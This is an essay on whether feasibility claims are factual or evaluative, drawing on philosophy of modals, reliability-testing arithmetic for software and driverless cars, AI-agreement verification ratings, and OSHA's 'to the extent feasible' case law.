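Whether the warehouse owner can fit every cart with a laser scanner within eight months depends on which facts are held fixed. If these are the laws of nature, the price of the scanners and everything she owns, fitting the scanners is consistent with them, so she can do it. If we add the fact that she keeps both of her warehouses, and she has no other way to raise the money, fitting the scanners is no longer consistent with the facts, so she cannot do it. The meaning of "can" and the price of the scanners are the same in both cases. The owner and her critics may simply have different sets of facts in mind.

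F may also contain rules or moral principles. "You can't park here" usually means that parking would break the rules, not that the car won't fit. Someone who tells the owner "you can't sack half your staff to pay for scanners" probably means that it would be wrong. If "infeasible" worked exactly like "cannot", it would have this moral sense too, but it doesn't seem to. Drivers don't call parking on a double yellow line infeasible. The comparison with "can" is therefore good evidence that infeasibility claims depend on what the speaker holds fixed, but weaker evidence that this includes moral principles.

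Southwood concedes that an account like Kratzer's may accurately describe how people use the word "feasible". He rejects it as a theory of feasibility because it is too permissive, since speakers often include desirability among the things they hold fixed. His concession helps the evaluative view. If speakers often do this, many ordinary infeasibility claims contain value judgements, even if philosophers have good reasons to want a concept without them.

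### Whether moral judgement affects what seems possible

Experiments suggest that people's moral views affect what they regard as possible. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman, in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), gave adults short descriptions of people facing a problem and asked whether various responses were possible. The responses were ordinary, immoral, irrational, improbable or contrary to the laws of nature. Some participants had to answer within about a second and a half, and others had to wait at least that long. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral and irrational acts impossible.

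Phillips and Cushman conclude that adults have a default sense of what is possible, which often excludes immoral acts and differs from what they say when they reason explicitly. This difference makes it harder to use the result as evidence about what "possible" means. People were less likely to call immoral acts impossible when they had time to think, which should not have happened if "possible" meant something like "morally acceptable".

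Research on children supports the same conclusion. In *Differentiating "Could" from "Should"* (2018), Andrew Shtulman and Phillips compared how children and adults judge events that break physical laws, moral rules or social conventions. Young children often denied that immoral or unconventional events could happen, whereas adults separated what could happen from what should. If "could" had a moral meaning, one would expect children to learn it as they mastered the language, but they seem to grow out of treating immoral events as impossible.

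Joshua Knobe and Zoltán Gendler Szabó address meaning more directly in *Modals with a Taste of the Deontic* (2013). In one case from this literature, a ship's captain must lighten his vessel in a storm. People are more inclined to say that the storm forced him to throw cargo overboard than that it forced him to throw his wife overboard. Knobe and Szabó propose that someone is forced to do something when she has no relevant alternative, and that moral considerations affect which alternatives people treat as relevant. When the captain could save the ship only by drowning his wife, people still regard refusing as an option. On their view, values help determine which possibilities are under discussion, much as context determines the fixed facts on Kratzer's account, but they are not part of the word's definition.

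Participants in these studies judged everyday stories and invented dilemmas, not engineering proposals. If professionals think in similar ways, someone in a hurried design meeting may overlook withdrawing a profitable product because it seems unthinkable, even though the firm could easily do it. That would help explain why people call such options infeasible, but the claims would still be false.

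Southwood reports an experiment in which he and Matthew Lindauer found that people resist calling something feasible if it has serious costs, but that stating the costs explicitly can "cancel" the resistance. Similarly, a speaker who says "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but she can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself, because "some" does not mean "not all". If "feasible" meant partly that a safeguard's costs were acceptable, stating those costs should not make people more willing to use the word.

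Southwood considers this evidence apparently fatal to cost-based accounts, and it does count heavily against putting cost into the definition. But he allows that cost may still help to determine the context in which people judge feasibility. A defender of the evaluative view could therefore adopt the weaker claim that value judgements often affect what speakers mean by "infeasible" on a particular occasion, though they are not part of the word's general meaning.

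### Deliberating about the unacceptable

Southwood's main objection, which does not depend on how people talk, is that feasibility claims must settle what the options are before anyone weighs them, and a judgment about cost cannot do that. His example is a communist utopia that people could bring about only through massive violations of human rights. Perhaps they should not even deliberate about doing so, but Southwood argues that the fault in deliberating would be moral. The prospect is alarming because they could decide to commit the violations and then commit them.

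Suppose a dam is about to fail, and the engineers can save a city only by opening gates that will flood a village. If one engineer says that opening the gates is infeasible because losing the village is unacceptable, and the others believe her, they will stop considering what may be their best option.

A defender can reply that whether a cost is "undue" depends on the alternatives. Losing a village is not an undue cost if the alternative is losing a city, so opening the gates is feasible after all. This gives the right answer about the dam, but people must now compare the options before they can say which are feasible, so they can no longer use feasibility to decide which options to compare.

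Carey offers a way to accept that result. He argues, against Southwood, that feasibility judgements do more than fix the options for deliberation. People also use them to predict what will happen, to assign blame, and to compare options throughout deliberation, not just at the start. If two routes lead to the same valuable goal, for example, one being more feasible is a reason to choose it. Carey grants that fixing the options may in a sense come before the other functions, but he denies that this makes it the only one.

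Carey's argument weakens the objection to cost-based accounts, though he does not defend them. When a review board calls a requirement infeasible after weeks of analysis, it is often reporting the result of deliberation. The word "infeasible" has several functions and may be suited to this one too. The board would mislead people only if it presented its verdict as proof that there had been no considerations to weigh.

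Southwood mentions two further objections, which are easier to answer. One, which a referee suggested, adapts the philosopher G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. Someone who learns that fitting the scanners would be extremely costly can still sensibly ask, "But is it infeasible?", which suggests that the two ideas differ. However, "extremely costly" does not mean "unacceptably costly", and a definition can be correct without being obvious, which is why people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O.

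The other objection concerns the word "achievable" in "achievable without undue cost". If it means "feasible", the definition is circular. If it means something like "likely to succeed on trying", then a cost-based account is just a probability-based account with an extra condition. A defender can accept the second reading and say that an outcome is feasible for an agent if and only if

P(success | the agent tries) ≥ t, and the cost of success is not undue.

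This definition is not circular, and it still requires a value judgement about whether the cost is undue. But an engineer could estimate the probability without making that judgement, so a defender who adopts the definition can no longer claim that the facts and the evaluation are inseparable.

### Feasible given what?

Most of these disputes rest on the assumption that there is one correct yes-or-no notion of feasibility. Guillery argues against that assumption in his thesis and in *The Concept of Feasibility*. He thinks it is sensible to respond to the question "Is participatory democracy feasible?" by asking what is being held fixed. It may well be infeasible given present voters, parties and electoral rules, but feasible given only the deepest facts about human nature. Guillery sees no reason to regard either answer as the proper use of "feasible".

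Which facts should be held fixed may depend on the decision being made. Guillery imagines a small party that wants participatory democracy. When its members are deciding whether to assemble a parliamentary coalition now, they can plausibly treat public opinion and the other parties as fixed. They cannot treat public opinion as fixed when deciding whether to start a campaign to change it. Similarly, a cart manufacturer may take today's sensors as given when it plans this year's production, but not when it decides whether to pay for research into better ones.

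In Guillery's definition, speakers choose which facts to hold fixed, but the test they then apply is always the same. An outcome is feasible for an agent if, given those facts, she could bring it about "safely" and "competently" through intentional action. "Safely" means that she would also succeed in similar circumstances, which rules out flukes such as the blindfolded player's bullseyes. "Competently" means that her success would be due in sufficient part to her own skill. An archer does not meet this condition if a guardian angel with a wind machine steers her stray arrow back to the target, even if the angel is reliable.

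He also argues that accounts with a single notion of feasibility force us to treat unlike cases alike. If "feasible" means that someone would succeed if they tried, then either all motives count as limits on feasibility or none do, although a pathological fear seems to be a limit and a tendency to get distracted does not. Wiens's account defines the feasible by the resources people have or could obtain, and Guillery asks how many times people may convert one resource into another. Allowing only one conversion excludes some easy plans that take two steps, while allowing any number includes many outcomes that people reasonably call infeasible, such as proportional representation in the United Kingdom. Guillery admits that none of this is conclusive, since someone might devise a better single account.

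Guillery's position undermines the idea of one factual boundary between the feasible and the infeasible, but in the thesis he denies that feasibility is an evaluative concept. He thinks Räikkä confuses whether people can do something with whether they can do it in a desirable way. For example, critics who call anarchism infeasible usually mean that no society could abolish its state while keeping people safe, not that no society could abolish its state at all. They take the value of safety for granted.

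Adding moral truths to the facts held fixed would not help Räikkä either. If it is wrong to dismiss half the staff to pay for scanners, the owner cannot do so and act rightly. But Guillery points out that moral truths do not seem able to make an outcome impossible if we describe it in non-moral terms. The wrongness of the dismissals would not stop the owner from fitting the scanners.

Guillery recommends describing the whole outcome, including the steps that lead to it, without using moral terms. People can then judge which outcomes are desirable and ask whether they are feasible. The owner might describe hers as "every cart has a scanner, nobody loses a job and the firm keeps both warehouses". Prices, loans and contracts determine whether she can achieve all of that. Showing that she can't does not settle whether she may insist on all of it, which is a question of value.

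Somebody still has to choose what to hold fixed, and the word "infeasible" can hide that choice. Spiekermann argues in *Political Feasibility is Political* that theorists who appeal to "ought implies can" give the impression that a conceptual limit is at work, when their claims usually depend on a political choice about what to hold fixed. The reasons for the choice can be partly empirical, as when a theorist assumes that people won't always cooperate at their own expense. But Spiekermann considers the choice value-driven at its core, and he wants theorists to state and justify it. Even Räikkä, who counts moral costs as part of feasibility, warns in a passage quoted by Lawford-Smith that people tend to reject new suggestions as "impossible" or "utopian".

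If the owner says "I cannot fit the scanners and keep both warehouses", her critics can ask why she should keep both.

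## The view that facts and verdict can be reported separately

An engineer can tell the critics what the owner could achieve with both warehouses and what the owner could achieve after selling one, but not whether the owner should keep both. Defenders of the separation view want experts only to describe what each budget, deadline and method can achieve, and to leave the choice of limits to someone with authority, such as a legislature, a regulator or a company's board.

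The experts contribute conditional reports, statements of the form "with this budget, deadline and method, the agent can reach this level of safety". For the carts, one report is "with £300,000 and eight months, the owner can reduce failures to stop to 10 in every 100,000 incidents". The word "feasible" doesn't appear in it, so people who disagree about what the word means can still agree about the report. Someone who thinks £300,000 is too much to ask can accept the report and argue about the money separately.

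The view is both a theory of what "infeasible" means and a proposal about how experts should speak. It works only if experts can write conditional reports without making their own value judgements, and if those reports are complete enough and short enough to base a decision on.

### Applying a standard and endorsing it

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a similar division in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He thought people used "value judgement" for two different things. A characterising judgement estimates how far something meets a given standard, while an appraising judgement approves or disapproves of it. In his example, a physiologist who finds that an animal has too few red blood cells to be normal, and so judges it anaemic, makes a characterising judgement. If she adds that anaemia is bad, she also makes an appraising judgement. She can judge the animal anaemic without disapproving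 of its anaemia, although disapproving of it requires first judging that the animal is anaemic.

The same distinction applies to cost. Suppose a regulator defines an "acceptable cost" as no more than 1% of a firm's annual turnover. An accountant can find that the scanners exceed this limit while thinking that the limit is far too low. She has applied the standard without endorsing it. An infeasibility claim can therefore presuppose a value judgement that the speaker doesn't share.

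Facts and verdict can be reported separately only if somebody has set a standard. If the regulator's rule specifies only "at reasonable cost", the accountant has to decide what is reasonable before she can apply the rule, and it becomes hard to distinguish applying the standard from endorsing one. Physiologists face a mild version of this problem, because blood counts vary gradually from normal to low and someone has to decide where low begins.

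### Assessing risks and managing them

American regulators adopted a division of this kind in the 1980s. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a committee of the US National Research Council considered how agencies should decide whether to restrict chemicals that might cause cancer, and distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, agencies examine whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. They then choose among possible regulations in risk management, considering engineering, economic, social and political factors as well as the risk.

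The committee did not think that assessors could avoid judgement. Laboratories usually give animals large doses, while people encounter small ones, and the data often fit several different curves between the two. An assessor who picks the most cautious curve will report a larger risk. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write guidelines for them in advance, so that assessors would not make them afresh for each chemical. It wanted agencies to keep the two questions apart, but advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation, partly because they and the people who use their work need to talk to each other.

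An infeasibility claim can answer both how large the risk is and whether to excuse the owner from the rule. The finding that the scanners would still fail 10 times in 100,000 answers only the first question. When someone calls the rule "infeasible", her listeners may not notice that she has also answered the second.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

The clearest published examples of conditional reports concern testing. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

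(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The engineer therefore needs about 3,000 incidents without a failure to show that a cart fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 incidents. If one failure occurs, she needs about 4,700 incidents in total.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at a NASA research centre, considered much stricter requirements in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That is about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, so by the 3/p rule the engineers need about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

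| Copies of the system running at once | Time needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 340,000 years |
| 10,000 | 340 years |
| 3.4 million | 1 year |

Butler and Finelli's own figures are about a third of these, because they calculated the average time until the first failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. The limit of ten is a claim about budgets, but their conclusion hardly depends on it, because an agency with a thousand times as many copies would still have to wait for centuries.

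Butler and Finelli also looked for shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In data from one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version fails once in a million executions and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.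 Butler and Finelli argue that ruling out rare joint failures would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

They did find an exception. If a system received only one input a month and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

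Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. They dislike both options but do not choose between them, as experts should under the separation view. Their result is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It concerns what engineers can demonstrate by testing, and a program might meet the requirement even if nobody could show that it did.

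### From 100 cars to 4,000

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

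A developer who wants to show that the cars are better than human drivers needs far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock call test-driving on this scale "an impossible proposition" if the aim is to demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale.

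The results for larger fleets follow by division.

| Cars driving without pause at 25 mph | Miles a year | Time for 275 million miles | Time for 11 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 million | 12.5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 219 million | 15 months | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 2.2 billion | 6.5 weeks | 5 years |

The figure of 275 million miles depends only on the death rate and the level of confidence, so it is the same whatever the developer's budget. The 12.5 years also depends on the number of cars, and therefore on the budget. The level of confidence is a choice too, and Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. According to the objection from inductive risk, this choice depends on how bad a mistake would be.

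In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list accepted Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic but asked why they had assumed only 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock had also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years instead of 400. But the contributor then cited Tesla's annual sales, and if the fleet consists of customers' cars, the evidence would be collected after the cars had gone on sale.

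Something similar has since happened with robotaxis. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company has more than 4,000 vehicles and drove 50 million of those miles in the last three months. At that pace, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million in July 2026, ten years after they published it.

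This does not mean that Waymo has met the standard. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, mentions a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a consistent comparison would count this one. If it were the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the standard. Waymo also operates in only a handful of cities, where the human death rate may differ from the national average. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but developers keep changing the software. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

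Developers have largely dropped the condition that they must first demonstrate safety on the road. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes it as common practice to start with a few vehicles and add more if no surprises occur. Waymo calls its mileage data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Their arithmetic is still correct, but it does not determine whether a company may put cars on public roads while still collecting the evidence, because that depends on how much risk other road users should have to accept.

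Testers have also developed methods that need fewer miles before release. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testers can quickly detect a system this unsafe. It is harder to show that a good system rarely kills anyone, because testers must also have grounds for thinking that the simulator reproduces rare and deadly situations about as often as they occur on real roads.

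A conditional report would distinguish Kalra and Paddock's claim from Butler and Finelli's better than the word "infeasible" does. A larger budget can make 275 million miles of test driving feasible, but it makes no practical difference to the testing of life-critical software.

### Ratings that assume political will

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) applied conditional reporting to a question with much less data. They asked how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to restrict the development of advanced AI, for example by tracking the specialised chips that developers need. They rated the feasibility of each mechanism and estimated how long it would take to design and implement.

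All the ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means a mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the mechanism is either a very difficult technical project or particularly intractable politically. A register of who owns AI chips and where they keep them is rated "High", with an estimated time of less than a year. Adding a secure, tamper-proof device to chips, which would let inspectors check how the chips are used without seeing the owner's secrets, is rated "Medium", with an estimate of two to five years.

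Scher and Thiergart assume the political will exists, so most of their time estimates reflect research and engineering. Readers can then weigh how soon a measure could be ready against how much access it requires. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost at once, if governments let them in. Chips that securely report their own location would require less access, but Scher and Thiergart think such chips are at least two years away. They also warn readers not to confuse what AI companies do to save money with what a state could do if it had to.

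The ratings have two weaknesses as conditional reports. A reader who sees "Low" can't tell whether the obstacle is technical or political, although the assumption was supposed to set most of the politics aside. The ratings also cover only one level of political will, so a government that expects much less can't work out how they would change. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and describe their estimates as quick and preliminary. They conclude that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible", and say in the same sentence that it would take substantial political will. Anyone who repeats only the first half makes a much stronger claim than they did.

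### One report or several

Carey's view that feasibility judgements have several functions complicates conditional reporting, because each function requires different facts. To decide whether to blame someone for failing to act, we ask whether she would have succeeded if she had tried, and we ignore her reluctance. To predict what will happen, we have to treat her reluctance as an obstacle. Carey imagines campaigners against capital punishment who have good reason to think that voters care more about the cost of executions than about human dignity. The voters could vote out of respect for dignity, and we may blame them if they don't, but it would be irresponsible for the campaigners to plan on it. A third function is comparison, for which we ask whether a proposal is similar enough to something that has succeeded elsewhere.

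Carey thinks that speakers can use "feasible" for all these purposes as long as they make clear which one they have in mind. An expert may not need to write a separate report for each. If the warehouse owner can succeed only by trying, then

P(success) = P(she tries) × P(success | she tries).

Suppose the first factor is 20% and the second is 70%. A regulator who wants to know how many warehouses will soon have scanners needs the product, 14%, while someone deciding whether to blame the owner needs the 70%. A report that gives both factors serves both readers. If it gave only the 14%, the owner's reluctance would look like inability, and if it gave only the 70%, the regulator would be too optimistic. The expert could add what the owner was able to do a year ago, for readers who want to trace the blame to an earlier decision, and a list of similar warehouses that have fitted scanners, for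 readers who want a comparison.

Scher and Thiergart assume political will, which in effect sets the first factor close to 1. Their ratings therefore suit a government deciding whether to pursue an agreement, or critics who later ask whether it could have done so. Someone forecasting whether countries will be inspecting each other's data centres by a given year also needs an estimate of political will.

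The chance that an agent will try is harder to separate from the verdict than the chance that she will succeed. The chance that the owner will try may rise from 20% to 90% if the regulator threatens to close the warehouse. An expert who reports 20% has therefore assumed something about enforcement, which is part of what the regulator must decide. The expert can instead give one figure for each possible penalty, but this makes the report longer.

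### Choosing what goes into the report

A full report on even a modest safety rule would be very long. If an engineer considered ten methods, five budgets, five deadlines and three levels of confidence, she would have 750 combinations to describe. She could shorten the list by leaving out every option that is worse than some other option in at least one respect and better in none. The remaining options are the feasibility frontier.

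Which options lie on the frontier depends on which drawbacks she counts. Suppose a fourth safeguard is a fence that keeps people out of the carts' path. It costs £400,000, takes nine months to install and leaves 10 failures per 100,000 incidents. The scanners achieve the same failure rate for less money and less time, so the engineer drops the fence. But if the scanners also record where every worker goes and the fence doesn't, adding a column for privacy puts the fence back on the list. No technical fact determines whether she should include that column.

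Counting crashes raises the same problem. Police reports supply much of the data on human drivers, but robotaxi companies must report even trivial contact to the American government. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, had to decide which robotaxi crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included crashes in which an airbag went off and excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. By this standard, only 22% of 736 crashes counted. The choice is sensible and makes the comparison fairer, but another team could have chosen a different standard. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a broader complaint from the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who says that summary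 safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Even if such figures are all accurate, a city official who cares about blocked streets will not find what she needs in them.

Some options are left off the list because researchers lack the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can compare crash rates per mile only for companies that publish their mileage. A report on "what driverless cars can achieve" may therefore describe what the most open companies achieve, and those companies may not be typical.

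A defender of the separation view can reply that leaving something out does not make the rest false. What the engineer says about the scanners is true whether or not she mentions the fence. This reply succeeds when she reports that the owner can comply, since one working method is enough to show that. But to establish that no method will meet the requirement, she must have considered every method, and a single omission can make her conclusion false. Butler and Finelli considered several alternatives to plain testing before reaching their conclusion, and still allowed that someone might discover a new way to validate software that relies on several versions.

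The official making the decision could reduce the problem by telling the engineer beforehand which drawbacks and methods to cover. The engineer could then add anything the official had missed, and they could repeat this until neither had more to add. That is close to the exchange between assessors and managers that the National Research Council's committee wanted to preserve. But the official can't ask about a drawback she has never heard of, so she won't learn that the scanners track the staff unless the engineer thinks it important enough to mention.

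## Whether a cost limit is part of the technical finding

In the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress told the Secretary of Labor to regulate toxic substances so as to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". Congress thus chose the limit and left experts at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Labor Department, to work out what is achievable within it. OSHA's engineers and economists can find the answer if "feasible" is a purely technical word. But if it includes a judgement about how much protection is worth paying for, officials make that judgement every time they call a stricter limit infeasible.

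### The cotton dust case

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). It concerned byssinosis, or "brown lung", a disease people get mainly from breathing cotton dust. Mill workers first have symptoms such as a tight chest on Mondays, after a weekend away from the dust, then on other days too, and eventually all the time. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease.

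In 1978 OSHA limited the dust in yarn-making to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), averaged over an eight-hour day. The industry had proposed 500. OSHA expected 25% of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis at that level, compared with 13% at 200. A textile workers' union had asked for 100, but OSHA refused because it thought that limit was beyond the industry's "technological capabilities". OSHA set a looser limit of 750 for weaving, partly because it doubted that engineers could control the dust there "even with massive expenditures". Both findings fit the factual view well, because they concern what the available methods could do rather than what anyone was willing to pay.

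OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $656.5 million, most of it for ventilation and other engineering controls. The industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and the benefits. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, consulted three dictionaries and concluded that "feasible" means "capable of being done". OSHA therefore had to choose the most protective limit that the industry could achieve, and the Act did not require it to weigh the benefits against the costs. Brennan wrote that Congress had already done the balancing by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

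He pointed out that Congress uses different words when it wants an agency to compare costs with benefits. For example, a 1978 law on offshore drilling requires the safest technology that is "economically feasible", except where the extra benefits clearly do not justify the extra cost. The exception would be redundant if a technology had to be worth its cost to count as feasible.

"Feasible" must mean more than "capable of being done", because the mills could have ended their workers' exposure by closing. An earlier draft of the Act required the standard that would "most adequately and feasibly" protect workers. During the debate in Congress, Senator Peter Dominick objected that this might mean "the prohibition of the occupation itself", and he helped to write the final wording, which he thought ruled that out. When Brennan called the dust limit achievable, he meant that the mills could meet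 it and still spin cotton. The mills were in the same position as the warehouse owner who could comply by parking her carts, except that in their case Congress had decided that the activity should continue.

The majority did not settle where the cost limit lies, although this is the best-known ruling on the meaning of "feasible". OSHA had found that cotton firms would remain profitable and competitive in the long run. Its consultants had concluded that even a stricter rule, costing $2.7 billion, would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole. In a footnote, the majority left open whether a rule that did threaten an industry's long-term profitability could be "feasible".

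Justice Stewart dissented over the evidence. The $543 million figure came from two employees of firms that made dust-control equipment, who had assumed looser limits than OSHA's for most of the work. One of them had declined to estimate the cost of OSHA's limit for spinning because he thought getting the dust below 500 was impractical. OSHA decided the figure was too high for the looser limits and adopted it for its own stricter ones. Stewart called this "unsupported speculation". The majority accepted the estimate because the industry had withheld more detailed data and the Act requires only the best available evidence. Stewart and the majority both treated the cost as a fact that OSHA had to estimate, but they disagreed about how good the estimate had to be.

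Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger, thought that members of Congress had been unable to agree on whether OSHA should compare costs with benefits, and had written "to the extent feasible" to hide the disagreement. He asked why the phrase should cover economic obstacles but not administrative or political ones. He concluded that Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic choice about lives and money to unelected officials.

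The disagreement between Brennan and Rehnquist matters for the separation view. If Brennan is right, the Act already contains a value judgement, and OSHA only has to apply it. On Rehnquist's reading, Congress wrote "feasible" without setting a limit, so the experts have to choose one themselves. The history supports Rehnquist at least in part, because the Act neither defines "feasible" nor gives a figure for acceptable cost.

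### The two-part test

Lower courts have supplied some of what Congress left out by requiring OSHA to show that a limit is both technologically and economically feasible. Much of the wording comes from *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, a 1980 decision about lead by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court upheld most of the lead rule but told OSHA to reconsider whether the rule was feasible for a number of industries.

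*Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman, 2016) describes the two parts of OSHA's feasibility test. For technological feasibility, OSHA must show a "reasonable possibility" that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. The technology must already be in use or be advanced enough for industry to refine and distribute it before the deadline. For economic feasibility, OSHA must show that the costs will not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if they ruin some marginal firms.

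Together, the tests supply most of the parts that everyday infeasibility claims omit.

| Part of the claim | What the American tests supply |
|---|---|
| Agent | The typical firm, or the industry as a whole |
| What is held fixed | The industry goes on existing and competing |
| Deadline | The compliance date in the rule |
| Cost ceiling | The point at which costs threaten the industry |
| Chance of success | A "reasonable possibility" |

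An official who applies them still has to decide how likely a "reasonable possibility" is, which firms make up "the industry" and what counts as a threat to it.

### Who has to be able to pay

If the same tests applied to the driverless carts, a rule could bankrupt the warehouse owner and still be economically feasible, as long as the warehouse industry survived. She might truthfully say she could not afford the scanners, and a court could accept her figures but still uphold the rule, because the legal test applies to the industry as a whole rather than to her firm.

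OSHA begins with a simple screen. It generally presumes that a limit is economically feasible if the annual cost of compliance is below 1% of an industry's revenues and below 10% of its profits. If R is annual revenue and P is annual profit, the cost C must satisfy

C < 0.01 × R and C < 0.1 × P.

The profit condition is stricter whenever profits are less than a tenth of revenues. An industry with profits of 4% of revenues would fail the screen if compliance cost more than 0.4% of revenues.

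OSHA's reasons for these figures are mostly empirical claims that economic data could confirm or refute. In the passages Waisman quotes, the agency says that fuel prices, rents and taxes can easily change a firm's costs by 1% in a year, and that most industries can raise their prices to some extent. Costs below the figures are almost certainly bearable, but the figures don't mark the point at which an industry would fail, and OSHA says that there is "no hard and fast rule". When costs exceed either figure, OSHA looks more closely at whether customers would accept higher prices and whether the industry has survived similar shocks.

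Even a detailed cost analysis can leave a question that cannot be settled with data. OSHA calculated that a strict limit on hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, would cost electroplating firms 2.7% of their revenues and 65% of their profits. It thought that a 2.7% price rise was unlikely to eliminate the industry, but it was concerned that older and less profitable firms might be unable to pass the cost on, which could alter the industry's competitive structure. The number of those firms that would close is a factual matter, even if it is hard to predict, but whether they are "marginal firms" that a rule may ruin or part of the competitive structure that it must preserve depends on how much disruption the law should tolerate.

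The result can also depend on where officials draw the boundaries of an industry. Suppose a limit would close 8 of the 10 firms that plate one kind of aircraft part, and those 10 are among 400 metal-finishing firms. The limit would close 80% of the industry if the 10 firms count as one, but only 2% if the industry is metal finishing. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, critics of this approach, argue that officials can manipulate the outcome in this way. Driesen's reply, *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), concedes the possibility but shows that comparing costs with benefits has the same weakness. When a court reviewed a ban on most asbestos products, the cost per life saved was about $2 million to $4 million for the whole ban, but $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone.

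Whether a safeguard is feasible can also depend on the order in which officials act. As Driesen reports, Masur and Posner point out that an industry's ability to bear a new cost depends on what earlier rules cost it. An industry might be able to afford either of two safeguards but not both. Whichever one the regulator required first would be feasible, and the other would then be infeasible, even though the technology had not changed.

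### What counts as a method

The value judgements discussed so far have concerned money. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a *Harvard Law Review* study of how the agency set limits for four substances, gives reasons to doubt that the technological half of the test is free of value judgements.

The courts allow OSHA to set limits that no plant has yet achieved. In practice, the study found, OSHA relied on controls that were "commonly known, readily available" and already in use to some extent. It did so mainly because it has to support its findings with substantial evidence, and it gets most of its information by visiting workplaces and surveying firms, which shows what firms already do. When OSHA calls a limit technologically infeasible, it may therefore mean only that it could not prove in court that industry would find a way to meet it.

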